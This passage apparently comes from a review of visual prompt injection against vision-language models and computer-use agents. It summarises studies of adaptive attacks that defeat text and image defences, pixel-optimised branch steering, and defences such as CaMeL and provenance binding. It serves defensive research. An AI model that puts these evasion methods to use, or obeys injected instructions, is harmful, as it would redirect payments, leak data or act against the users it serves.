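| Mistral-Large-3 | −0.71 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.80 | −0.6 |

For text that the models can read, the relationship mostly disappears, and for Claude it reverses. The distance seems to measure how legible the text is more than how likely an attack is to succeed. The distance also tracked ASR when the researchers blurred, rotated or otherwise altered text of a fixed size. This fits the same explanation, since heavy blur had both the largest distance and the lowest ASR on three of the four models.

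### Could the distance serve as a detector?

As it stands, a defender probably couldn't use d to detect attacks, because computing it requires the text of the attack, which a defender doesn't have. OCR software could extract any text in the image, but an ordinary invoice would also lie close to its own text, so closeness alone wouldn't identify an attack. The study included no harmless images, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

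The distance was also a poor guide to which kinds of attack succeed. Prompts from the GPTFuzz method had the smallest average distance, 1.07, yet never succeeded as images on GPT-4o. Prompts from the TAP method averaged 1.12 and succeeded 38.4% of the time. The distance could more realistically be used in designing defences, to estimate whether a given blur makes text unreadable. This would avoid repeated calls to an expensive model.

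Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, then tested whether reducing the distance between an image's vector and the text's vector makes an attack more successful. They started with text that was too small, rotated, blurred or otherwise degraded, and optimised pixel changes of up to 32/255 to reduce that distance. They used four open embedding models and had no access to the target VLMs.

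Optimisation raised the ASR on heavily blurred text from 0% to 28% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0% to 10% on GPT-4o. On text rotated by 90 degrees, the ASR rose from 0% to 22% on Claude and to 16% on GPT-4o. The researchers tested only 50 prompts, chosen because they had worked as plain text on both models but failed as degraded images. Some would probably have succeeded on a second try without any optimisation. That can't explain the result for blurred text on Claude, though, because the ASR there had been only 0.7% over all 1,000 prompts.

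Making the text more readable didn't always help the attacker. With 6-pixel type, GPT-4o failed to read the text 10 times instead of 35, but it refused 28 times instead of 10, and only one attack succeeded. An ordinary-looking payment command might not trigger such refusals.

The results matter for any filter that treats illegible text as safe, since the model may read text that a person or OCR software can't. They don't show that an attacker can defeat a defence that blurs images, because Balakrishnan and Mendapara blurred the image before adding the optimised changes. A defender who blurs an incoming invoice also blurs the attacker's changes. They did not test any detector, and the optimisation took about two and a half hours per image.

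### Attacks that transfer to commercial models

Recent attacks align an image's vectors on several open encoders at once and rely on the result transferring to closed VLMs. *Adversarial Prompt Injection Attack on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoTTA, one of the pixel attacks that Chen and colleagues later tested. CoTTA adds a faint overlay of the attacker's sentence to the image, makes the image imitate a picture of that sentence, and matches the image's vectors to those of the sentence as text. The total change stays within 16/255.

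When the models described 100 photographs, the attacker's sentence was counted as present in the output 74% of the time on GPT-4o, 53% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 2.5 and 7% on Claude 4.5. The judge accepted any output with a similarity score above 0.3 out of 1, although the researchers call this a strict test of the exact sentence. The average score on GPT-4o was 0.339, so the successful outputs averaged at most about 0.46, and most were presumably loose versions of the sentence. The attack was more exact when the target was "None of the above", a stock answer to multiple-choice questions, which it produced 82% of the time on GPT-4o. It seldom produced an exact tool call in Chen and colleagues' test.

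Ding and colleagues tested no defences. The closest available evidence comes from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). Its attack alters a photograph so that its overall vector and groups of patch vectors align with those of an unrelated target picture on five open models. An attempt succeeds if the VLM describes the altered photograph and the target picture similarly enough. The table gives the average ASR of this attack and two earlier ones across six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

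| Defence | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| TVM (smoother reconstruction) | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend (learned purifier) | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO (learned purifier) | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

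Even the best defence left the strongest attack working more than half the time. DISCO's relative reduction was 53% against M-Attack-v2 but only 31% against the newest attack, so testing it only against M-Attack-v2 would have made it look considerably better. The att success rates are probably somewhat high, because all three attacks did about ten points better on the 100 image pairs in this test than on the full set of 1,000. The study doesn't report how the defences affected descriptions of clean images.

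Although the attacker had not prepared for JPEG, compression lowered the ASR by only five points here, compared with 95 points for the original illusions on ImageBind. The compression may have been milder, but the images also had to work on five models and under changes of brightness and colour, so they probably can't depend on the fragile patterns that compression destroys.

Newer models are still vulnerable. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five more models without added defences, and the attack success rate ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) found that a related attack also transfers to versions of commercial models that reason before answering.

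### No tests on agents

Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested JPEG compression and the comparison of altered copies only on encoders. Akbarian and colleagues tested generative reconstruction on an encoder connected to an image or text generator, not on a full VLM assistant. Jia and colleagues tested six defences on full commercial VLMs, but the models only had to describe a picture. None of these studies tested a defence on an agent that can call tools.

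A wrong description of an image could lead an agent to take a wrong action without any injected command. If the clerk has asked the assistant to pay whatever has been approved, and the assistant mistakes an unsigned invoice for a signed approval, it will schedule the payment on the clerk's own instruction. A defence that looks for planted instructions, such as ARGUS or a text filter, would find none.

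## How much protection is left when the attacker adapts?

A defence that stops 99 of 100 prepared attacks may stop far fewer once the attacker adapts to it. For attacks that use small pixel changes, BPDA and EOT let the attacker calculate changes that get past the defence. These methods help much less with words, because the attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount and measure the effect, and has to learn from failed attempts instead.

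### Adapting without gradients

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes candidate injections, scores them by trying them on the defended system, and uses the most promising to propose better ones. Attack methods differ mainly in how they produce new candidates.

In a search attack, a language model rewrites earlier attempts. Nasr and colleagues showed their attacking model some past injections, the defended system's responses, and a second model's scores from 1 to 10. Their program kept a varied set of candidates so that the search didn't settle on one idea too early. Chen and colleagues used a similar search in Repeat-After-Me. *AGENTVIGIL* searches through a tree of variations. It succeeded 71% of the time against o3-mini agents on AgentDojo, and 70% of the time against GPT-4o agents on VWA-Adv, a benchmark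 of attacks on web agents that process images. These rates are nearly double those of handwritten attacks.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the attacking model itself. The model writes several versions of an injection, and training then makes it more likely to use the kinds of wording that scored well. Nasr and colleagues also gave this model the methods section of the paper that introduced each defence. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the attack failed almost completely at first, then had a few partial successes and improved quickly, so a test that stopped early would have made the defence look strong.

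Automated attacks can also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Against a defence called StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all successful attacks by hand.

In human red-teaming, people look for weaknesses by hand. They are slower than a program, but they can work out why an attempt failed and invent a different approach.

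### Twelve text defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by a team that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

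The 12 defences work in four ways:

- Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO change the prompt.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

Training on known attacks gave very little protection. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, and the search attack raised it to 96%. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 98% of the time against RPO. Data Sentinel was reported to miss almost no injections, but an adaptive attack bypassed it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

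The next table shows results on AgentDojo for an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template from the benchmark, and the search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. The median covers only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
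| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard held up best against adaptive attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Fixed attacks would not have shown a difference between PIGuard and MELON, because both blocked every one.

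The results were less one-sided on GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, so both defences gave some protection against a capable attacker in this test. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would produce high success rates here too, but they did not test this.

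### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge gave them a user's request and a harmful action to make the agent perform. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers did not tell them whether a defence was in place. Participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

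People and the search attack both tried the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario, while the search attempted each one only once. Three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

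Most individual submissions failed. For example, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, compared with 11.1% without the defence. The published rates include a few defended challenges at 0.0%, although, according to the paper, participants beat every challenge. Rounding or a stricter count that also required the agent to finish the user's task could explain this.

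Success rates per submission are a poor way to rank defences, because participants differed in skill and didn't put the same effort into every challenge. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it, but Spotlighting probably didn't make the agent that much more vulnerable.

### What carries over from text to images?

All of these experiments used text, so the success rates don't transfer directly to images. *Reading Between the Pixels* found that some models, including GPT-4o, resist instructions in images better than typed ones.

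Defences for text and images also differ. A developer can put markers around a typed document, but putting them between the words of a scanned page requires editing the picture. A text detector can't inspect an image until another program has converted it to text. Image defences such as blurring have no close equivalent for text.

The attack method carries over to typographic injection. To search for wording that works, an attacker only needs to be able to change the words and observe the response. Such a search produced most of Repeat-After-Me's success on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. An image also gives the attacker more to vary, such as text size. Cheng and colleagues found that enlarging a printed instruction from 8 to 20 points raised its success on LLaVA-v1.6-72B from 2% to 69%, though three smaller models in the same family did not obey it at any size. A defence tested against one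 text size may therefore look effective only because the attack is weak at that size.

Human red-teaming is less useful for testing defences against perturbation and embedding-space attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that simple gradient programs break image defences far more reliably than people can, but that people still often do better than programs at attacking language models. Human red-teamers would therefore add little to a test of SmoothShift, but could add a lot to a test of QuISE or ARGUS.

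Training on fixed attacks probably fails for images as well. According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when it searches for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for. FARE and TeCoA search only for small pixel changes, so there is no reason to expect them to stop a printed command.

### AgentTypo: adapting the picture and the words

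In *AgentTypo*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence from images. They attacked web agents on three test websites, using the 77 attack goals in VWA-Adv. The attacker might be a dishonest seller who controls a product picture and wants the agent to report a false price or add the product to the cart.

AgentTypo adapts the attack in two ways. It searches, without involving the agent, for a size, colour and position that make the added text readable to several captioning models but change the picture's appearance as little as possible. It also uses a language model to rewrite the words over up to 20 rounds, drawing on the agent's responses and a library of past successes.

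The table compares AgentTypo with AgentAttack, an earlier method that makes small pixel changes. An attack counted as successful only if it worked in all three trials. In the last column, the attacker also controls text that the agent receives alongside the image.

| Model | AgentAttack, image only | AgentTypo, image only | AgentTypo, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 22% | 44% | 75% |
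| GPT-4o | 23% | 45% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 43% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12% | 37% | 54% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14% | 31% | 52% |

The models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the difference between the methods is more informative. When the goal was to make the agent report a false email address, AgentTypo succeeded 65% of the time and AgentAttack never did. Chen and colleagues also found that pixel attacks were weak when they had to produce an exact tool call.

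The appearance of the text mattered a great deal. Attacks that kept the original wording and searched only over size, colour and position succeeded 41% of the time on GPT-4o. The same wording succeeded only 5% of the time when inserted into the page's text.

Li and colleagues tested one defence, in which a smaller VLM captions each image and blocks it if the caption reveals an instruction. This lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 68% to 21%. They don't report a false-alarm rate or any test of an attack revised to get past the detector. The attack they used, AgentTypo, was also unusually easy to detect this way because it selects text that captioning models can read. An attacker who expected the detector would look for text that the agent reads but the smaller model misses. It isn't known how often such text exists, so it's unclear how much of the reduction would remain against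 that attacker.

### Jailbreaks against several safeguards

More evidence about layered safeguards comes from jailbreaks. It applies only indirectly to injection, because many of these safeguards look for harmful content.

*Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 VLMs, nine of them commercial. Its attack has a separate component for each kind of safeguard. One rewords the request to get around the model's safety training, one adds text that misleads content filters, and one alters the image so that its vector resembles that of a malicious system prompt. Human judges counted 58.5% of attempts as successful overall. The rate on commercial models ranged from 20% on GPT-4.1 to 90% on Grok-2-Vision.

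The altered image worked on models that the attacker had not used to make it. Yang and colleagues optimised one image on MiniGPT-4's encoder and tried it, without the other two components, on five other open VLMs. On average, 53.5% of harmful requests succeeded with the image, compared with 14.5% without any attack. On Llama 3.2, the newest of the five, the rate rose only from 10% to 17.5%.

The attack was only partly adaptive. Yang and colleagues designed it to get past filters and optimised the misleading text against open ones, but they did not tune it to each target. Its success against a filter depended heavily on the requests. The text got past Llama Guard 3, an open content filter, every time with one set of requests and 5% of the time with another. The full attack was also less effective than the image alone on Qwen-VL-Chat, succeeding 35% of the time compared with 67.5%.

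*PolyJailbreak* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to combine changes to the text and the image, with up to 15 steps per request. Without an added defence, the attack succeeded on 83% of requests on average across eight VLMs. AdaShield, which adds a protective prompt, reduced the average to 47%. ECSO, which converts the image to text so that the model's ordinary safety training can apply, reduced it to 42%. On GPT-4o, each defence reduced the rate from 97.5% to about 45%. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already the most resistant, AdaShield reduced it from 34.5% to 7.8%.

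Wang and colleagues do not clearly state whether they optimised the attack again with each defence switched on. If they did, AdaShield and ECSO stopped nearly half of an adaptive attacker's successes, which would be a fairly good result. If they only replayed attacks built on the undefended models, an attacker who adapted would probably succeed more than 42% to 47% of the time.

Attackers may not need to tune an attack to each defence. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) trained one attack strategy and used it unchanged against four safeguards on GPT-4o, including AdaShield. The strategy did 5 to 15 percentage points better than an earlier method that refines each attack individually. The lead was largest against separate guard models, where the earlier method lost much of its effectiveness.

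### How attempts add up

If a defence lets through 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, using the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ). The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose that one company in ten uses an assistant that falls for 10% of attempts, and the other nine use assistants that never do. The average success rate is still 1%. But after 100 attempts on each company, the attacker will have succeeded against about 10% of them, not the 63% expected if every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success.

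AgentTypo shows a similar effect. On GPT-4o, its attack succeeded about 32% of the time with five rounds of rewriting and 69% with 25. If each round had the same independent chance of success, 32% after five rounds would imply 85% after 25. The actual rate was lower, even though the attacker learned from each round, so some goals were probably much harder to achieve than others.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker can use a failed attempt to work out what to change. Attempts can also be too similar to count separately. If an assistant always gives the same response to the same invoice, sending it 100 times is no better than sending it once. The formula is therefore useful as a warning about small percentages, but a measured curve of success against number of attempts is much better evidence.

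### Which visual defences have faced an adaptive attacker?

The table summarises how the main defences against visual injection were tested. "Fully adaptive" means the attacker knew how the defence worked and optimised against all of it. "Partly adaptive" means the attacker prepared for only part of the defence, or searched for ways past it without full knowledge of it or without the strongest known methods.

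| Class | Defence | Kind of test | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typographic | Dyslexify | Defence-oblivious | Used fixed sets of misleading labels |
| Typographic | QuISE | Defence-oblivious | Used images from existing benchmarks |
| Typographic | ARGUS | Defence-oblivious | Used fixed instructions in one layout |
| Typographic | Seven simple defences against Repeat-After-Me | Defence-oblivious | Finished the search before the defences were added |
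| Typographic | Caption detector against AgentTypo | Defence-oblivious | Did not revise the attack |
| Typographic | Warnings in OpenClaw | Partly adaptive | Searched with the warnings in place |
| Perturbation | Adversarially trained encoders | Fully adaptive | Probably used the trained model's own weights |
| Perturbation | SmoothShift | Fully adaptive in a separate test | Used BPDA and EOT |
| Perturbation | DBD | Fully adaptive, except for its detector | Used BPDA and EOT |
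| Perturbation | SmoothVLM | Defence-oblivious | Prepared for other kinds of processing |
| Steganographic | Filters and compression in Pathade's study | Defence-oblivious | Did not rebuild the payload for each filter |
| Steganographic | Image processing against Odysseus | Partly adaptive | Trained the payload to survive similar distortions |
| Steganographic | Averaging pixels before shrinking | No measured test | |
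| Embedding-space | JPEG compression on ImageBind | Fully adaptive | Optimised through an approximation of JPEG |
| Embedding-space | Comparing altered copies | Partly adaptive | Prepared for JPEG but not for the detector |
| Embedding-space | Vote over VAE reconstructions | Partly adaptive | Optimised through the VAE, without BPDA or EOT |
| Embedding-space | Six filters against Jia and colleagues' attack | Defence-oblivious | Built the images without the filters |

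All the fully adaptive tests concern perturbation or embedding-space attacks, for which researchers already had standard gradient methods. None of the typographic or steganographic defences has been tested against a fully adaptive attack. The fully adaptive tests measured whether an attack could cause wrong answers or attacker-chosen labels, not whether it could trigger an exact tool call.

The informed attacks defeated DBD and JPEG compression almost completely, while SmoothShift kept part of its protection. The drop in protection from oblivious to adaptive tests therefore varies too much to estimate for a defence that has faced only oblivious tests.

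### Is a fully informed attacker realistic?

Developers can reply that no real supplier has the model's weights, a description of the defence and unlimited queries. They can also argue that a defence is worth having if it makes attacks harder, even if they remain possible. *The Attacker Moves Second* does not refute this, because it deliberately tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that should take. The paper also accepts that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks, and calls them useful but limited.

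Keeping a defence secret seems to help only a little. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with full information. Participants in the competition succeeded without knowing whether there was a defence. But the search attack on the detectors had access to their confidence scores, which a company doesn't have to reveal to its suppliers.

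The attacker often needed only a few more queries to get past a defence. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median rose from 13 to 14. PIGuard raised it to 46, which an automated attacker could still manage easily, and it also caused many of the user's tasks to fail.

Limiting an attacker's attempts makes a partial defence more valuable. Suppose a defence reduces an injection's chance of success from 5% to 1% per invoice. A supplier who can send five invoices then has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 23%, if the attempts are independent. With 500 invoices, the chance is above 99% with or without the defence. A company can limit attempts by blocking a supplier after the first detected injection.

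However, the supplier may be able to practise elsewhere. If the clerk's firm uses a public service with its standard safeguards, the supplier can open an account, test invoices there, and send the firm only one that has already worked. Repeat-After-Me showed that some injections also transfer between models, so the supplier can reuse a successful one against many companies instead of finding a new one for each.

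The reply is strongest for a firm that keeps its defence private, gives each supplier few chances, and can notice failed attacks. But it is not a good reason to skip adaptive tests, because a developer who says that a defence makes attacks difficult needs an adaptive test to measure how difficult.

### What would an adequate test need?

In tests of typographic injection, the attacker should search over wording and appearance together while the defence is running. Skilled people who have been given a full explanation of the defence should also try to beat it. Tests of QuISE should include words that the VLM can read but the OCR software can't locate, and tests of ARGUS should include unfamiliar layouts and injections that also let the model answer the user. Researchers should report the attacker's success after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, so that a company can compare the results with the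 number of attempts it would allow.

BPDA and EOT are suitable tools for testing perturbation defences, but most tests need a different goal. The attacker should try to make the model produce a chosen account number or tool call while also attacking any detector. It helps to repeat the attack with more steps, more random draws and a larger perturbation budget. If a much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful, the attack is probably faulty. For a closed model, the test should also include images optimised on several open models with the defence in place.

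A steganographic test should let the attacker rebuild the payload to survive the company's own image processing. For an image-scaling attack, that means giving the attacker the company's resizing method. If the defence is steganalysis, the attacker should train the hiding method against the detector, and the defender should then retrain the detector on the new images. The test also needs images with random hidden bits, to check that any change in the model's behaviour comes from the message.

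For embedding-space injection, the attacker should optimise through the whole defence, including any random reconstruction, vote or comparison of copies. If an attack on a VAE fails because gradients are hard to calculate, testers should repeat it with BPDA and EOT, and with a method that uses only the system's outputs. They should then check what the agent does with the altered image, since an image that matches "a signed approval" in the encoder does not necessarily lead the assistant to schedule a payment.

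## Do safeguards around the model work whatever the kind of attack?

A company can also limit the harm if an attacker fools the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) classifies such measures as system-level defences, which enforce security outside the language model, for example by separating privileges, tracking where information came from or checking each tool call against a policy. These defences don't have to recognise an attack, so one might expect them to work equally well against printed words, altered pixels and hidden payloads.

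### Fixing the plan before anything reads the invoice

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on an idea that Willison published in 2023. The idea is to use two language models and keep the one that plans away from untrusted content. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes its parts. For the clerk's invoice, they would work as follows:

1. The clerk asks the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice. A planner model receives this request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that reads the total, looks up the supplier's account in the firm's records and schedules the payment.
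2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the total, the interpreter gives the invoice to a second model. This quarantined model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter stores the value with tags, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small Python function that checks the tags and allows or blocks the call. For example, a policy could block any payment to an account number that came from an invoice.

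The security argument is easiest to follow in the notation used earlier, where an undefended assistant computes y = M(S, Q, D) from the developer's instructions S, the clerk's question Q and the supplier's document D. Slightly simplified, CaMeL splits this into

P = Planner(S, Q)

v = Reader(D)

y = Run(P, v)

where P is the program and v the values that the quarantined model reads from the document. D does not appear in the first line, so nothing the supplier does to the invoice can add a step to the program. This holds for every kind of visual injection, because the argument never mentions how the image carries the attack.

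But the document (D) still affects the program's action (y) through the value that the quarantined model extracts (v). An instruction in an invoice to email the firm's archive to the supplier has no effect, because the program has no such step. The program will, however, pay a false total if the invoice causes the quarantined model to report one. A policy can reject an account number because of where it came from, but the total has to come from the invoice, so checking its origin can't show whether it is correct.

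*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes two further limits. Someone who understands the task has to write the policies by hand, since no method derives them automatically. The design also can't handle tasks whose steps are in the untrusted content. If the clerk asks the assistant to do whatever a letter requests, the planner can't write the program without reading the letter.

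According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. AgentDojo's tools return structured data instead of images, so this result is not direct evidence about visual injection.

### From tool calls to mouse clicks

A computer-use agent looks at a screenshot, clicks or types, and looks again. This conflicts with CaMeL's main rule, because the planner would have to see an untrusted screen before every step. The agent's actions are also more ambiguous than a command to send an email, because a click at certain coordinates could log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

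Foerster and colleagues therefore have the planner write one long program in advance, with a branch for each situation the agent is likely to meet. Their version, CaMeL-NOVA, repeats three steps:

- **Observe.** A quarantined VLM describes the screen or finds the coordinates of a button.
- **Verify.** A quarantined language model compares the description with a condition in the program, such as whether a cookie notice is visible.
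- **Act.** The interpreter chooses the matching branch and makes the click.

The programs for computer use are much longer than CaMeL's, averaging 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo. About half of the steps in the computer-use programs were fallbacks that did not run. The researchers left out CaMeL's policies because it is hard to write a rule about a click without knowing what the click does. Their experiments therefore show what the separation achieves without those policies.

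### What does the separation cost?

The researchers used OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice, to test whether agents could still complete tasks with CaMeL-NOVA. They first ran three agents without the defence, then reran each agent with it on the tasks that agent had solved.

| Model that reads the screen | Solved without the defence, one attempt | Solved again with it, one attempt | Solved again with it, at least once in five attempts |
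|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |

Foerster and colleagues report that Claude retained up to 57% of its performance, but this counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeds, and so assumes that something can pick out the successful one. For a user who needs a task done in one attempt, the relevant figure is 28%. Some of the loss is probably chance, because an undefended agent would also fail a few of its 109 tasks on a second run. On the other hand, the researchers limited the undefended agent to 15 steps, which held its score to 37.7%, compared with its published score of 58.1% with 50 steps.

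The paper also reports a 19% improvement for small models. UI-TARS scored 24.4% on the whole benchmark without the defence and 29.0% with it, but the defended agent had three attempts at each task. Its score on first attempts alone, calculated from the published figures, was 22.0%. The defended agent also had a frontier model to plan for it, while the undefended agent did its own planning.

The defence may reduce performance less as planners improve. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved, all three screen-reading models scored within about three percentage points of each other, so most of the difference in performance seems to come from the planner. The defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one.

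### Steering a permitted choice

An attacker who can't add a step to the program may still influence which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrate it in two ways. They assume the attacker knows the task and can roughly predict the program. This is a strong assumption, but most browsing programs contain the same routine steps.

The first attack uses one of those steps, closing a cookie notice. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. When the program asked where the notice was, the quarantined VLM returned the location of the fake. The click took the agent to the attacker's page, even though the planner had written every action the agent took.

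Two extra checks gave only partial protection. The first, which compared the click with the page's underlying structure, caught advertisements in Google's fixed format, which the page labels as advertisements, but missed those in a format that lets the advertiser supply the code. The second used another VLM to inspect the screenshot, but it couldn't reliably recognise the fakes without also stopping harmless tasks.

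The second attack is a perturbation injection. The researchers optimised the pixels of a banner on a medical website until UI-TARS clicked the link for a particular drug instead of the link for a database of natural products, and its output included a plausible reason for the choice. The drug link was genuine, so neither the page's structure nor the screenshot looked wrong, and the attack passed even the strictest version of the checks. The demonstration covers one page and an open model whose weights the attacker had, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would work on a closed model.

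How much harm an attacker can do depends on the program. One false reading is enough to misdirect a routine click, but redirecting a transfer of funds would probably take several coordinated ones.

### Tracking hidden text from the moment of decoding

*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) applies origin tracking to steganographic injection. In its scenario, an attacker sends an email with a command hidden in the signature's company logo. The victim uses a group of agents to summarise the inbox, and one agent calls a tool that decodes the logo. The agents then pass the decoded text along until it looks like ordinary internal output.

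The defence works in the software layer between the agents and their tools. In this case the layer uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for tool calls. Whenever a tool t returns something, the layer labels the output

untrusted, if t ∈ 𝒟 or any input to t is untrusted

where 𝒟 is a list of tools that decode content, such as OCR software and steganography extractors. The label therefore spreads to everything derived from the decoded text. The layer signs each label with a secret key and keeps its own record of which untrusted items have entered each agent's context. When an agent requests a critical action, such as sending an email or exporting passwords, the layer checks this record and blocks the action if an untrusted item could have influenced it.

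The researchers call the method provenance binding. They tested it with 24 payloads, combining three hiding places (lowest bits, frequency patterns and metadata) with eight ways of wording or disguising the command.

| Defence | Attacks that leaked secrets |
|---|---|
| None | 24 of 24 |
| Keyword scanner | 15 of 24 |
| Filter that looks for patterns of intent | 15 of 24 |
| Untrusted labels without signatures or a separate record | 0 of 24 |
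| Provenance binding | 0 of 24 |

Simple labels did as well as the full method here. The other parts mattered only when the researchers assumed that the attacker also controlled one of the agents. Without the separate record, that agent could present a valid label from an unrelated, harmless tool. It could also forge a label and send it to a checker in another system if there was no signature.

These results mostly confirm that the software follows its own rule. Provenance binding blocks anything that came from a listed decoder, whatever the text contains, so disguises that could defeat a text filter make no difference, and the 24 payloads are not really 24 independent tests. The agents also ran on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the 100% leak rate probably reflects how the researchers connected the agents more than how readily current models follow hidden commands.

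Yocam and colleagues describe the protection as independent of the carrier (how the image hides the text). Their argument requires every decoder to be on the list and all communication between agents to pass through the layer.

The first condition is hard to meet for typographic injection. If a VLM reads a printed command directly from an invoice, no decoding tool runs, so nothing labels the command as untrusted. A company could label every outside image as untrusted on arrival, but the layer would then block payment of every legitimate invoice. In the study, a similar problem limited agents to 67% of legitimate tasks until the researchers added an audited procedure for clearing trusted items, which raised the figure to 100%. But whoever clears an invoice would still have to notice that something was wrong with it.

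### VPI-Bench: agents with their usual safeguards

*VPI-Bench* tests agents that use neither of these designs. Its 306 cases use copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The malicious instructions appear in pop-ups, chat messages and emails, and most would have the agent send out private data, tamper with the user's files, or both. The attacker doesn't know the user's request or which agent will read the page.

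The benchmark covers eight agents. Two Claude models had full control of a computer through Anthropic's framework, and six models worked only in a browser through the open-source framework Browser Use. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each agent completed the malicious task, and they agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
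|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, browser | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
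| Llama 4 Maverick, browser | 73.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

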